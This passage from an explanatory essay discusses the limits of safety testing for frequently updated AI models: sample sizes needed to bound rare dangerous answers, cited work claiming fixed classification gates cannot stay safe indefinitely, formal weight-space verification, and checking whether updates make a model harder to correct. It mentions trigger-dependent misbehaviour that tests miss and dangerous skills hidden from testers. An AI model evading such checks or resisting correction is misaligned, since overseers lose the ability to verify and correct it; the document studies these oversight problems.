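Acceptance tests can also cover conduct and dangerous skills, but checking for rare failures takes many requests. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model gives a dangerous answer less than once in 10,000 requests, a tester needs about 30,000 requests without a failure. Repeating this test for 1,752 releases a year would take more than 52 million requests. Extra tests also block more harmless updates. If a harmless update has a 95 per cent chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has only a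 36 per cent chance of passing them all.

Even a very large test would miss some failures, such as misbehaviour that depends on a trigger word. A low score for a dangerous skill may mean only that the testers didn't find the right way to ask for it.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) argues that this approach fails over a long enough period. It considers tests that classify updates as safe or unsafe by their observable features. If safe and unsafe updates overlap in those features, then under a broad class of error budgets no such test can both keep the total risk bounded and accept an unlimited number of good updates. In one calculation with a million proposed updates and a budget of one expected mistake, the best possible test of this kind accepts about 87 good updates. A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification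 Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), reports that none of the 18 configurations it tried met both conditions.

That conclusion is too pessimistic for a tester who can collect more evidence as the updates continue, because more evidence makes safe and unsafe updates easier to tell apart. In Wu and colleagues' formula, the number of problems needed for a gain of a given size grows slowly, from 236,000 to 660,000 over 1,752 tests. But the concern is reasonable for a tester who runs the same fixed test forever.

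Scrivens prefers to verify updates mathematically. If there is a limit on how fast behaviour can change as the weights move, then all weights within a certain distance of a safe setting are also safe. In the same calculation, such a verifier accepts about 500,000 updates with no mistakes. It is the most complete answer to the objection because it would cover conduct that no sampled question reveals. But it requires a formal definition of safe behaviour and a useful limit on how fast behaviour can change, and both are hard to obtain for a chatbot. Since refusals can drop sharply within five gradient steps, the safe distance might be too small for a chatbot to learn much.

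*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), a position paper that builds on the work of Wang and colleagues, recommends a different target. It argues that good behaviour now is not enough if an update has made the model harder to correct later. A developer could test for this by giving a copy of each candidate a small amount of corrective training and checking whether its behaviour changes as intended.

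Before approving a candidate, a developer could train copies of it a little further and test them. The theoretical case for this assumes that capacity grows without limit, so it is weaker for networks of fixed size. The practical case is better, because the extra training could expose fragility like that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose safety collapsed after small further changes to its weights. However, each candidate would need several extra training runs, and the developer would still have to guess which later updates to try.
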